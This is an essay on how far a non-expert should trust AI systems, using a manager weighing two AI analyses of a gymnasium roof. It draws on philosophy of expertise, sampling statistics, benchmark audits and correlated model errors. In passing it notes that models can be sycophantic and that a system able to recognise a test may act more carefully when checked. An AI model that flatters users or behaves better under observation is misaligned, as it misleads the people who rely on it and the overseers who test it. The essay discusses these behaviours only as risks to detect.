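AI systems answer so many questions that they could have much longer track records than any engineer, but developers keep changing them. GPT-6 Astra had a successor within months, and one version's record may not apply to the next. The record also has to cover the right kind of task. The manager could learn almost nothing about System A's structural work from a thousand correct answers about school budgets.

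Her own experience with the system is also limited evidence. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, remarks that he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. Passing that test shows little, because an analysis with the wrong snow load would look just as professional as one with the right one.

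The manager may do better by checking whether System A did the work it claims to have done. Goldman describes someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. The manager can look for similar evidence against System A. If it claims to have calculated the forces in every truss, she can ask for the calculation files, and she can check whether the building code clauses it cites exist. Missing files or invented clauses would be good reasons to stop trusting it. Finding everything in order would show only that it had done some work, which could still be wrong.

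### Does using the criteria take expertise?

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources are good signs of expertise and that people use them, but he denies that novices can use them to work out whom to trust when they don't already know. His main examples are public disputes, such as the one over climate change, where well-funded opponents have learned to imitate these signs.

Opponents of the scientific consensus on climate change can hire good debaters and find allies with excellent credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They explain away the consensus as groupthink, and to check this a novice has to judge whether climate scientists defer to each other too much. All scientists have to rely on colleagues, but the right amount varies by field, and Levy thinks only insiders can tell what it is. The opponents also point out that climate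 scientists need grants and want prestige, so both sides have interests that could bias them.

Track records have a similar problem even without dishonest opponents. If a mechanic replaces a driver's brake pads and the new ones work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the car needed them. To find that out, Levy says, someone would have to randomly assign many drivers to mechanics. The manager has the same difficulty with the four trusses.

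Worsnip attributes a more general version of this objection to the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen. To know that an expert has a good record, a person has to know whether the expert's past claims were true. Anyone who can find that out independently is in effect an expert already and has less need of one. Worsnip sees a dilemma in how to define "expert". People can easily find experts if the word means someone whom society treats as an authority, but those experts may not deserve trust. Requiring that an expert be reliably right solves that problem but makes experts hard to find.

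Levy's title comes from *epistemic trespassing*, philosophers' term for an expert passing judgement on questions in another field. A virologist who rules on the economics of lockdowns is usually unreliable, despite her expertise in virology. Levy argues that a novice who uses Goldman's criteria to settle a dispute between experts is also trespassing, with less training.

He thinks the criteria only let people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a fake institute will trust its fellows, just as someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they hire. He would rather change the environment so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. His model is the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped strangers do business once they could no longer rely on personal reputation.

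Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts that would record their credentials, their successes and any lapses of integrity. Courts and journalists could pick experts from it at random, so that interested parties couldn't choose the ones who agreed with them. A similar database for AI systems would need a separate entry for each version.

### What the criteria are still good for

Levy's argument is strong for long-running public disputes but weaker for the manager's question. He says that disputes tend not to last when the track records are easy to understand, because people look at the records and settle the matter. The disputes that last are therefore the ones where the criteria have already failed, and he takes most of his examples from those. The records of System A and System B on roofs like this gymnasium's are still unchecked, and nobody has spent years making the evidence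 about it confusing. The criteria may work much better for the manager than for someone trying to make up their mind about climate change.

Millgram and Nguyen's point has a gap as well. To check a record, the manager needs the answers to old questions, which she can find without being able to answer the new one. She could ask other school districts how much their roofs sagged after the panels went up and compare the measurements with System A's predictions, even though she could not have made those predictions herself. This works only for results that people can see, so it would not show how the roofs will cope with the worst snowfall in fifty years.

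Levy's concession may give a layperson most of what she needs. She doesn't have to justify trusting engineers from scratch. If she has good reason to trust the board that licenses them, she can extend that trust to a licensed engineer, and then to a system the engineer has tested. But if she starts by trusting a certificate that developers invented for their own products, following the criteria carefully will only extend her misplaced trust.

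It also helps to expect less from the criteria for judging experts. Guerrero separates four questions a novice might have: whether someone is an expert at all, whether they know more than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular statement of theirs is likely to be true. A novice cannot answer all four from a single source of evidence.

| Source | What the manager can use it for | What it leaves open |
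|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Finding disputed claims that she can check herself | Which system knows more |
| Agreement | Noticing that somebody must be wrong | Whether systems that agree are independent |
| Credentials | Extending trust from examiners she already has reason to trust | Whether the system is honest, and whether this answer is right |
| Interests | Avoiding a system whose supplier profits from one answer | Biases that all the systems share |
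| Track record | Predicting how this version will do on similar tasks with visible results | Rare failures and results that nobody sees |

The criteria are more useful for rejecting systems than for choosing among the rest. The manager can reject a system without knowing anything about trusses if nobody independent has tested it on structural work, if a panel company wrote its instructions, or if it cites building codes that don't exist. Levy agrees that the criteria filter out some unreliable sources.

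If System A and System B both pass, she still doesn't know which is right. Worsnip describes the philosopher Michael Huemer's advice that lay people should suspend judgement when experts disagree widely, because they probably can't settle a question that the experts couldn't. For the manager, that means not signing yet. But she may have a better chance of getting an answer than the lay people Huemer has in mind, because two AI systems can disagree about a question that human engineers find easy. She could take both analyses to a licensed engineer, preferably not one the panel company recommended, and ask why they differ. If one system has misread the drawings, the engineer may find the mistake much faster than they could do a full review.

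## How far to defer to a system that has proved reliable

Suppose the manager gets better evidence than credentials and debates. Structural engineers who work for neither developer test System A on several hundred old roofs they have already surveyed. They ask it yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular joint can carry a particular load, and it gets 90% right. (A later section covers how to establish a figure like that.) The manager, relying on her experience of looking after buildings, gets 60% of the same questions right.

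She then asks System A whether the weakest point of the gymnasium roof is in the middle, where the ceiling sags. It answers that the joint above the north door is weaker. The answer looks wrong to her, and she has to decide how much her own opinion should count.

### Preemption

Hardwig says little about what should happen to the reasons a layman already had when he defers to an expert. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a definite answer, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises it in two theses. Under the *preemption* thesis, an authority's belief gives the user a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces her other reasons rather than adding to them. For something to count as an authority under the *justification* thesis, the user must conscientiously judge that she is more likely to reach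 the truth by believing what it believes than by trying to work it out herself.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. Raz made it about buying and selling shares: someone who only sometimes follows a better investor will do worse overall than someone who always does. The manager's case shows why. If her mistakes are unrelated to System A's, 100 typical questions will come out like this:

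| | System A is right | System A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The manager is right | 54 | 6 |
| The manager is wrong | 36 | 4 |

If she always adopts the system's answer, she gets 90 right. They disagree on 42 questions, and the system is right on 36 of those. Suppose she overrides it on the third of the disagreements she feels most strongly about, but how strongly she feels is unrelated to who is right. She will then lose about 12 correct answers and gain 2, which leaves her with 80. Compromising between her judgment and the system's gives her a score between her own and the system's.

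### When overriding pays

Overriding the system raises her score only if she can tell its mistakes from its correct answers. She has 36 correct answers to lose and 6 mistakes to fix, so she must be more than six times as likely to override a mistake as a correct answer. If she catches 5 of the 6 mistakes and wrongly overrides 3 of the 36 correct answers, her score rises to 92.

That may be possible if she overrides the system only when she has information about the building that the system lacks, such as the duct that runs through one of the trusses. It is much less likely if she goes by whether an answer sounds right. The standard also rises quickly as systems improve. If the system is right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 66 times as likely to override a mistake as a correct answer.

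The manager's good overrides are consistent with Zagzebski's view. If the manager has good reason to think that she does better than the system on questions about ducts, the system doesn't count as an authority for her on those questions under the justification thesis.

The philosopher Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, objects to the track-record argument for it. An investor must either sell or not sell, but a believer can also suspend judgment. If the manager suspended judgment whenever she and System A disagreed, she would answer only 58 questions, but 54 of those answers (93%) would be right. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgment, and that the user does best by following it then too. But she accepts that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than finding truth could reasonably suspend judgment more often.

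If the manager suspends judgment on the 42 disagreements, she gives up 36 correct answers to avoid 6 wrong ones. By this rough calculation, suspending judgment is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as a correct one does good. Wrongly approving a roof over a room full of children easily meets that condition. She can use preemption to decide what to believe about the joint, but it doesn't establish that 90% reliability is enough for her to sign.

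### Should her own reasons count at all?

The main alternative to preemption is the *total evidence view*, on which the user treats an authority's answer as a weighty reason and adds it to her own. In the table, System A is right on 93% of the questions where the manager agrees with it and 86% of those where she disagrees. If she weighs her own opinion properly, she should be a little more confident in the system's answer when she agrees and a little less when she disagrees, but she should still give that answer in both cases, as she would under preemption. The difference in confidence matters mainly when she has to decide whether an answer is certain enough to act on.

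Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that even this small adjustment is usually a mistake. An expert has normally considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it again counts it twice. For example, the manager might doubt a favourable answer because the roof is fifty years old, but the date was on the drawings and System A may have allowed for it. Grundmann compares such reasons to how objects look under a red light. Once someone knows about the light, their looking red is no longer evidence that the objects are red, however vivid the colour is.

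He limits this to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on something outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. The first limit matters a lot for AI systems. A human engineer would probably have walked around the gymnasium and seen the sagging ceiling. System A had only the drawings, the data sheet and whatever the manager photographed, so the manager has much less reason to assume that its answer accounts for what she knows.

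Jäger (2015) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that preemption is especially problematic when the user and the authority already agree. An engineer who understands why a joint will hold would have to replace that understanding with the fact that System A approved it. Grundmann thinks relying on the expert is still safer for a layperson, who may have reached the right answer by luck. This reply works well for the manager but less well for the engineer, who needs her understanding for the next roof.

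### Answers that seem absurd

Critics of preemption often use the example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. If the doctor's advice replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no reason left to reject it. According to Grundmann, Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority because the advice is so outrageous. Grundmann objects that this brings back the reasons the advice was supposed to replace.

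Grundmann's solution is that an expert's answer replaces only reasons from the expert's field. The patient can still consider that he has never heard of anyone getting such a prescription, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. If five friends share a restaurant bill of €242 and one calculates that each owes €450, the others can reject this without redoing the division, since no share can be larger than the total. Laypeople's opinions can also sometimes outweigh an expert's. If 1,000 people who are each slightly better than chance at mental arithmetic independently get the same answer, Grundmann would believe them over an expert who is right 90% of the time.

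Grundmann accepts that a patient in an isolated community, with no way of learning what other doctors think, could rationally believe that he should take the 4,000 pills. He suggests that the patient might still need more evidence before swallowing them, because the standard for acting can be higher than the standard for believing. Many readers will probably see this consequence as a reason to reject the view. A patient may have excellent evidence that his doctor is competent and still be more certain that 4,000 pills an hour would kill him.

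But Grundmann is right that a true answer can seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show that the car isn't there, then lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but studies found that about 85% of people stay with their first choice. People who overrode a system whenever its answer seemed absurd would reject its correct advice to switch.

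### Lange's case against preemption

Some philosophers think AI systems can already be authorities in Zagzebski's sense. Rico Hauswald calls them *artificial epistemic authorities*. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, describes Hauswald's concept as a deliberate revision of the usual one, which requires an authority to have beliefs and give testimony. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also thinks some systems may qualify, because what matters is being reliable and knowing more than the user. Authority in this sense is relative to the user, so System A could be an authority for the manager but not for a structural engineer.

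Lange nevertheless rejects preemption for AI systems, arguing that three standard objections to it are even stronger in their case. One is uncritical deference. Because a system has an impressive record and hidden workings, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account when it hasn't. The manager would make this mistake if she kept quiet about the duct because System A was so good at trusses.

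Another objection, entrenchment, is that people who defer to a bad authority may lose the means of discovering that it is bad. Lange thinks AI systems make this harder to notice, because they can shape what users see and don't show hesitation or self-doubt. The point about hesitation applies more to a system that only labels X-rays than to a current language model, which can express doubt and write out its reasons, though these may not be accurate. The worry about shaping what users see is more serious, because if the manager has only read structural analyses from System A, she will have learned from it what a good one looks like.

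The remaining objection is that users who defer to a system give up their own reasons for a conclusion and get none in return. A doctor who accepts an automated diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it has a diagnosis but no reasons of her own for it. This is a bigger problem for professionals than for novices, who have few reasons of their own to give up.

Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view with a default. The user defers to an artificial authority unless at least one of four conditions holds:

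- The question is outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In the manager's case, the first condition would hold if the engineers had tested System A only on steel roofs and her roof was timber. The third would hold if System B had done as well in the same tests. The duct meets the fourth condition.

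In practice, Lange's rule is close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which also makes exceptions for new evidence and for disagreement among experts. They differ when the user's reasons come from the system's own field and the system has already considered them. Grundmann gives those reasons no weight. Lange's definition gives them some weight, but under his rule the user should still defer if none of his four conditions holds.

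Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close. The manager's test results would be a good start toward showing that System A qualifies, at least for the version the engineers tested.

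### An authority, a witness or an instrument?

Other philosophers deny that AI systems can be experts, however accurate they are. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They allow AI systems only a weak kind of authority in some contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. But in a 2023 working-paper version, they argue that a person who skillfully uses an AI system can form a "hybrid" with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

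This argument matters most for unfamiliar cases. If System A doesn't understand why trusses fail, its record on ordinary roofs may be a poor guide to how well it judges an unusual one. But on roofs like those in the test, the manager would still get more answers right by following System A than by following her own judgment.

Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability gives human experts a reason to be careful, but a thermometer gives reliable readings without being accountable to anyone. The objection is stronger as a point about who should be responsible for the roof than as a reason to disbelieve System A about a joint.

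Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something. Bell assumes that current AI systems have no intentions, so their output only resembles testimony. Where the resemblance is close enough, he recommends reasoning about these systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are.

People can also treat a system as an instrument. They can check a thermometer in ice water and boiling water without asking whether it is sincere. Zagzebski is willing to call satellite navigation systems authorities, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, reports that she includes thermometers. So preemption doesn't depend on a system being a person or having beliefs. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) also argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that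 "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not be exclusive categories.

The instrument view fits the manager's test results well, since they measure only how often System A is right. It fits less well when the system's answers depend on who is asking. A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what its owner hopes it will be, but language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. The engineers who tested System A didn't care whether a roof passed, but the manager wants her solar panels. If that shows in her questions, she may get less reliable answers than they did.

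### What to do when an answer looks wrong

None of these positions would require the manager to accept System A's analysis if it listed fourteen roof trusses on one page and twelve on another. They differ more over the joint above the north door, where her only reasons to doubt the system's answer are a sagging ceiling and a hunch.

| Position | What the manager should do about the joint |
|---|---|
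| Preemption (Zagzebski) | Believe the system, unless the answer is so absurd that she should stop regarding it as an authority |
| Preemption within the field (Grundmann) | Ignore her hunch about trusses, but look for contradictions, disagreement among engineers, or facts the system lacked |
| Total evidence (Lange) | Check the four conditions, and defer if none of them holds |
| AI lacks understanding (Ferrario and colleagues) | Have someone who understands structures use the system and judge its answer |
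| AI lacks responsibility (Mizrahi) | Get the answer from someone who can be held accountable for it |
| AI is an instrument | Treat the answer as a suspicious reading, and test the system on a similar roof with a known weak point |

The sagging ceiling matters more than the hunch because it is a fact about the building that System A may not have had. Lange suggests giving a system such information and asking for an updated assessment. The manager should send a photograph of the ceiling without saying which answer she prefers, since a sycophantic system might change its answer just because she objected. She can also start a separate conversation and say she disagrees, without including the photograph. If her disagreement alone changes System A's answer, she shouldn't take a change in its answer after she sends the photograph as confirmation that she was right.

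## Spot checks, track records and second opinions

The manager's 90% figure for System A came from engineers who had already surveyed several hundred roofs. Most principals have no such surveys, but they can often get a rougher figure by having experts check only a random sample of the system's answers. For some questions, they can skip the experts and wait to see whether the answers turn out to be right.

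### What a clean sample proves

Suppose several school districts have kept System A's answers to 5,000 questions about joints and trusses. The manager picks 300 at random and pays a structural engineer to check them, who finds no mistakes. The other 4,700 answers could still contain mistakes. If the system gets one answer in 200 wrong, about 22% of such samples would contain no mistakes.

To work out how high the error rate could be, call it *p*. Each answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, so a sample of *n* answers is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask which error rate would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

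(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean checks, the manager can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If it were higher, more than 95% of samples that size would have contained a mistake. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. That would also depend on what she had reason to believe before the check.)

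The bound holds only if the engineer notices every mistake. If he notices only a fraction *d* of them, he finds mistakes at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Clean checks | Highest plausible error rate if checkers catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The manager can estimate *d* by asking a second engineer to plant mistakes in some of the analyses and counting how many the checker finds. But planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the system's own, which would make the checker look better than he is.

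A sample that does contain mistakes gives an estimate with a margin of error. If the engineers' 90% came from 300 questions, System A's true accuracy on such questions is probably between 86% and 93%. Smaller samples have much wider margins. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got "six or seven" of ten research-level problems basically right. Even if the graders had settled on six, the model's success rate on such problems could plausibly be from 26% to 88%.

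The sample also has to be random, because the bound doesn't hold if the seller picks the answers. Checking the answers that look odd is a sensible way for the manager to find mistakes, but she can't use the results to estimate how common mistakes are among the rest.

### Errors the sample misses

Suppose System A makes a fatal mistake in one answer out of 2,000. About 86% of samples of 300 answers would contain no fatal mistakes. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the manager would need to check 30,000 answers and find no fatal mistakes, but that is six times the number of answers on file.

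The bound also counts a wrong bolt size and a collapsed roof as one error each. She can partly correct for this by separately sampling the answers where a mistake would be dangerous, such as approvals of roofs over classrooms. But the bound for each group then depends on the number of checks in that group. If she spreads 300 checks evenly over ten kinds of roof and finds no errors, the error rate for any one kind could still be as high as 10%.

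A sample also provides no evidence about kinds of question it didn't include, and its results may not apply to the next version of System A. The manager therefore needs a new sample for each new kind of roof and after each major update.

Finally, the bound assumes that the system would have given the same answers if nobody had been checking. A system that can recognise a test and is more careful during it will look more reliable than it is in ordinary use. The manager can make checks harder to recognise by sampling real work after the system has delivered it, so the question doesn't reveal whether anyone will check the answer. Sampling still wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in circumstances that haven't come up yet.

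### Letting events do the checking

Later events can sometimes show whether an answer was right without an engineer checking it, as when districts measure how much their roofs sag under the panels. These checks take little effort or expertise, but they cover only the roofs the manager approves, which aren't a random sample of the system's answers. If System A wrongly rejects a sound roof, nobody puts panels on it, so nobody discovers the mistake. A system that rejected half of all sound roofs could still have a perfect record on the roofs that got panels.

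Rare events are a problem too. A once-in-fifty-years snowfall has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, so there is about an 82% chance that the manager won't see one in the next ten. When one comes, it will probably hit all her schools together. Twenty roofs surviving the same storm would be better evidence than one roof surviving it, but much weaker evidence than if they had survived separate storms.

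Buyers can learn more by pooling their records. Among 5,000 roofs across a large country, about 100 a year would go through their local fifty-year snowfall. If none collapsed in three years, the rule for clean samples would put the failure rate in such snow below about 1%, provided the storms were independent enough to count as separate tests. Someone other than the seller would need to collect the reports. After three years, the seller might also have replaced that version of System A several times.

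### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can check the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure a system's accuracy on such questions using experts who know only part of the answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't the heart.

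The manager could use their method for sagging ceilings. Suppose a ceiling can sag because of an overloaded truss, a leak, a bad ceiling fixing or moving foundations, and she knows a specialist in each. She has 400 past cases. For each, she picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the cause was in that person's field. She can expect about 100 yeses and 300 noes. A yes identifies the cause, and a no rules out one of the four.

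The noes contain enough information to estimate System A's accuracy. Call the number of options *K* and the accuracy *A*. When the system is right, it never picks the eliminated option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and because the manager chose the specialist at random, each of these is equally likely to be the eliminated one. The system therefore picks the eliminated option at a rate of

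*r* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*.

If System A picked the eliminated cause in 20 of the 300 cases, *r* is 1/15 and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3/15, or 80%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2), where *q* is 1 − *r*, the share of cases in which the system avoids the eliminated option. Here *q* is 280/300, and 3 × 280/300 − 2 is also 80%. Using *q* itself, which is 93%, would overestimate accuracy because a wrong answer usually avoids the eliminated option too.

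With 300 noes, the estimate has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.5 points if an expert had fully checked all 300 answers. Matching the precision of full checks takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many noes as full checks, or 3.5 times as many here. If System A was right on 80 of the 100 yeses, combining the estimate from the yeses with the estimate from the noes, and giving more weight to the more precise one, narrows the margin to about 6 points.

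Yin and colleagues tested the method with small OpenAI models on standard multiple-choice tests. On every test, the average estimate from noes alone was within about four points of the model's score on the full dataset. But individual runs varied a lot. On one broad knowledge test, the standard deviation across three runs was 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the same number of full checks. Adding full checks made the estimates much steadier, but the combined estimate on GPQA was still more than five points too high.

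The method did worst when there were many options and the model was usually wrong. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate of the model's accuracy was 11% using only "no" answers, compared with 19% using full checks. At that accuracy, the formula requires roughly 70 "no" answers to replace each full check, and the researchers had 15.

The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones on three tests, but the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever worked better.

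The researchers generated the noes in these experiments from answers they already knew, without using real specialists. Real specialists who could choose which option to eliminate might pick the most absurd one, which the system would never choose, and the formula would then give 100% whatever the true accuracy was. Choosing the specialist at random avoids this, but specialists can still make mistakes. If they wrongly eliminated the right cause in four cases where System A had picked it, the count would rise from 20 to 24 out of 300 and the estimate would fall from 80% to 76%. Somebody also has to know that the list of possible causes is complete.

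### Benchmarks need audits too

A principal who can't organise a sample may rely on a published benchmark instead. Other people chose the benchmark's questions and wrote its answer key, and the key can be wrong. If the key were wrong on 5% of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions, a system that was right 90% of the time would score about 86%.

Answer keys to very hard questions can be much worse than that, and fewer people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems written and vetted by experts for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the organisation first estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review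 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June, together 42% of the set. Some of the corrections may have been minor, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the original estimate was probably far too low.

Automated marking has similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, a model writes a fix and a set of tests decides whether it works. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected any fix that didn't use a specific function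 name, even though that name wasn't in the task description. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

Those flaws make models look worse than they are, but public access to the tasks and their solutions made them look better. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could recall details of at least some of the tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. So a system can do better on a test than in ordinary work without any attempt to deceive.

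OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of those broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, and if that estimate is right, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests were weak enough to miss incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

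The first of these audits covered only tasks that a model often failed. That is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not ones that are too lenient, because nobody is surprised when a strong model passes. To find out whether the engineers' exam was fair to System A, the manager should have another engineer re-mark a random selection of questions, including ones the system got right.

### When two systems agree

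Asking a second AI system is much cheaper than hiring an engineer. Its agreement with the first is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if the two systems make their mistakes independently.

Suppose System A and System B are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64/68). Suppose instead that System B copies System A's answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise answers independently. System B is still right 80% of the time, but its agreement with System A is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

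| | Independent | B copies A with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 73.6% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13.6% |
| They disagree | 32% | 12.8% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 84% |

The copying makes the systems agree more often, so an unsuspecting manager would probably find the pair more reassuring.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to explain why followers add so little. Start with the odds that a claim is true, such as even odds that the roof will hold. When System A says that it will, multiply the odds by

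P(A says so, if true) / P(A says so, if false).

With 80% accuracy this is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 1. When System B agrees, multiply again by

P(B agrees with A, if true) / P(B agrees with A, if false).

If System B is independent, this ratio is also 4, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, as shown in the table. If System B always copies System A, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. If it copies with probability 0.6, the ratio is 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35, which gives the 84% in the table.

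The ratio is also 1 for what Goldman calls a *non-discriminating reflector*, a follower who agrees with the expert as often when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. It is 1 whether the follower agrees 40% or 80% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a minority can be more convincing than a majority. Three independent systems might predict that the roof will hold while six copies of a fourth predict that it won't. If each system is 80% accurate, the odds are 16 to 1 that the roof will hold, because the six copies count as one opinion.

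The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent until they had evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. Language models, too, have very often learned from the same sources.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

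*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements. It compares 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions and 349 models on about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

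Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the four-option questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who chose both for diversity would have had almost no way to tell how similar they were.

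Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two students who had never met might choose the same wrong answer for that reason. Mistakes shared in this way weaken the evidence from agreement as much as copying does.

The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern in law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because weaker models also voted and nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped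 that adding more models would cancel out their mistakes.

Forecasts are another useful test because they can eventually be checked against events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 if the correlation is 0.2.

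Part of that correlation is probably unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, all the forecasters who correctly called it unlikely are wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from other research, so the gap may reflect different questions as well as different forecasters.

The manager can measure the overlap between her own two systems on the engineers' questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. This is a better measure than agreement on all questions, because two good systems agree most of the time just by being right.

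Suppose her two systems each get 30 of 300 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, she would expect both to be wrong on about 3 questions and at least one to be wrong on about 57, an overlap of 5%. If both are wrong on 20 and at least one is wrong on 40, the overlap is 50%. The systems are then right 93% of the time when they agree, compared with 99% if their mistakes were independent.

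### Getting more from a second opinion

The manager can also check whether System A's answers are consistent. She can ask the same question again in a new conversation, or send the drawings with north and south swapped and see whether the weak joint moves to the other end. She can double the snow load, and if the system then reports that the trusses are safer, she will know it has made a mistake somewhere, even if she knows no engineering.

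Repeating a question catches only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% at least once, so its answers varied. But when Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved in any run, it solved none of them. If System A misunderstands drifting snow, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and its consistency will wrongly reassure the manager.

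Giving the second system different information may help more than choosing a different developer. Epoch sorted its collection of runs into six groups, and of the 165 problems that any model solved, 140 were solved in at least two groups. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that nothing else did and was the only one that could search the web. For the gymnasium, a system that sees new photographs or measurements from the roof space will probably be more useful than another that reads the same drawings.

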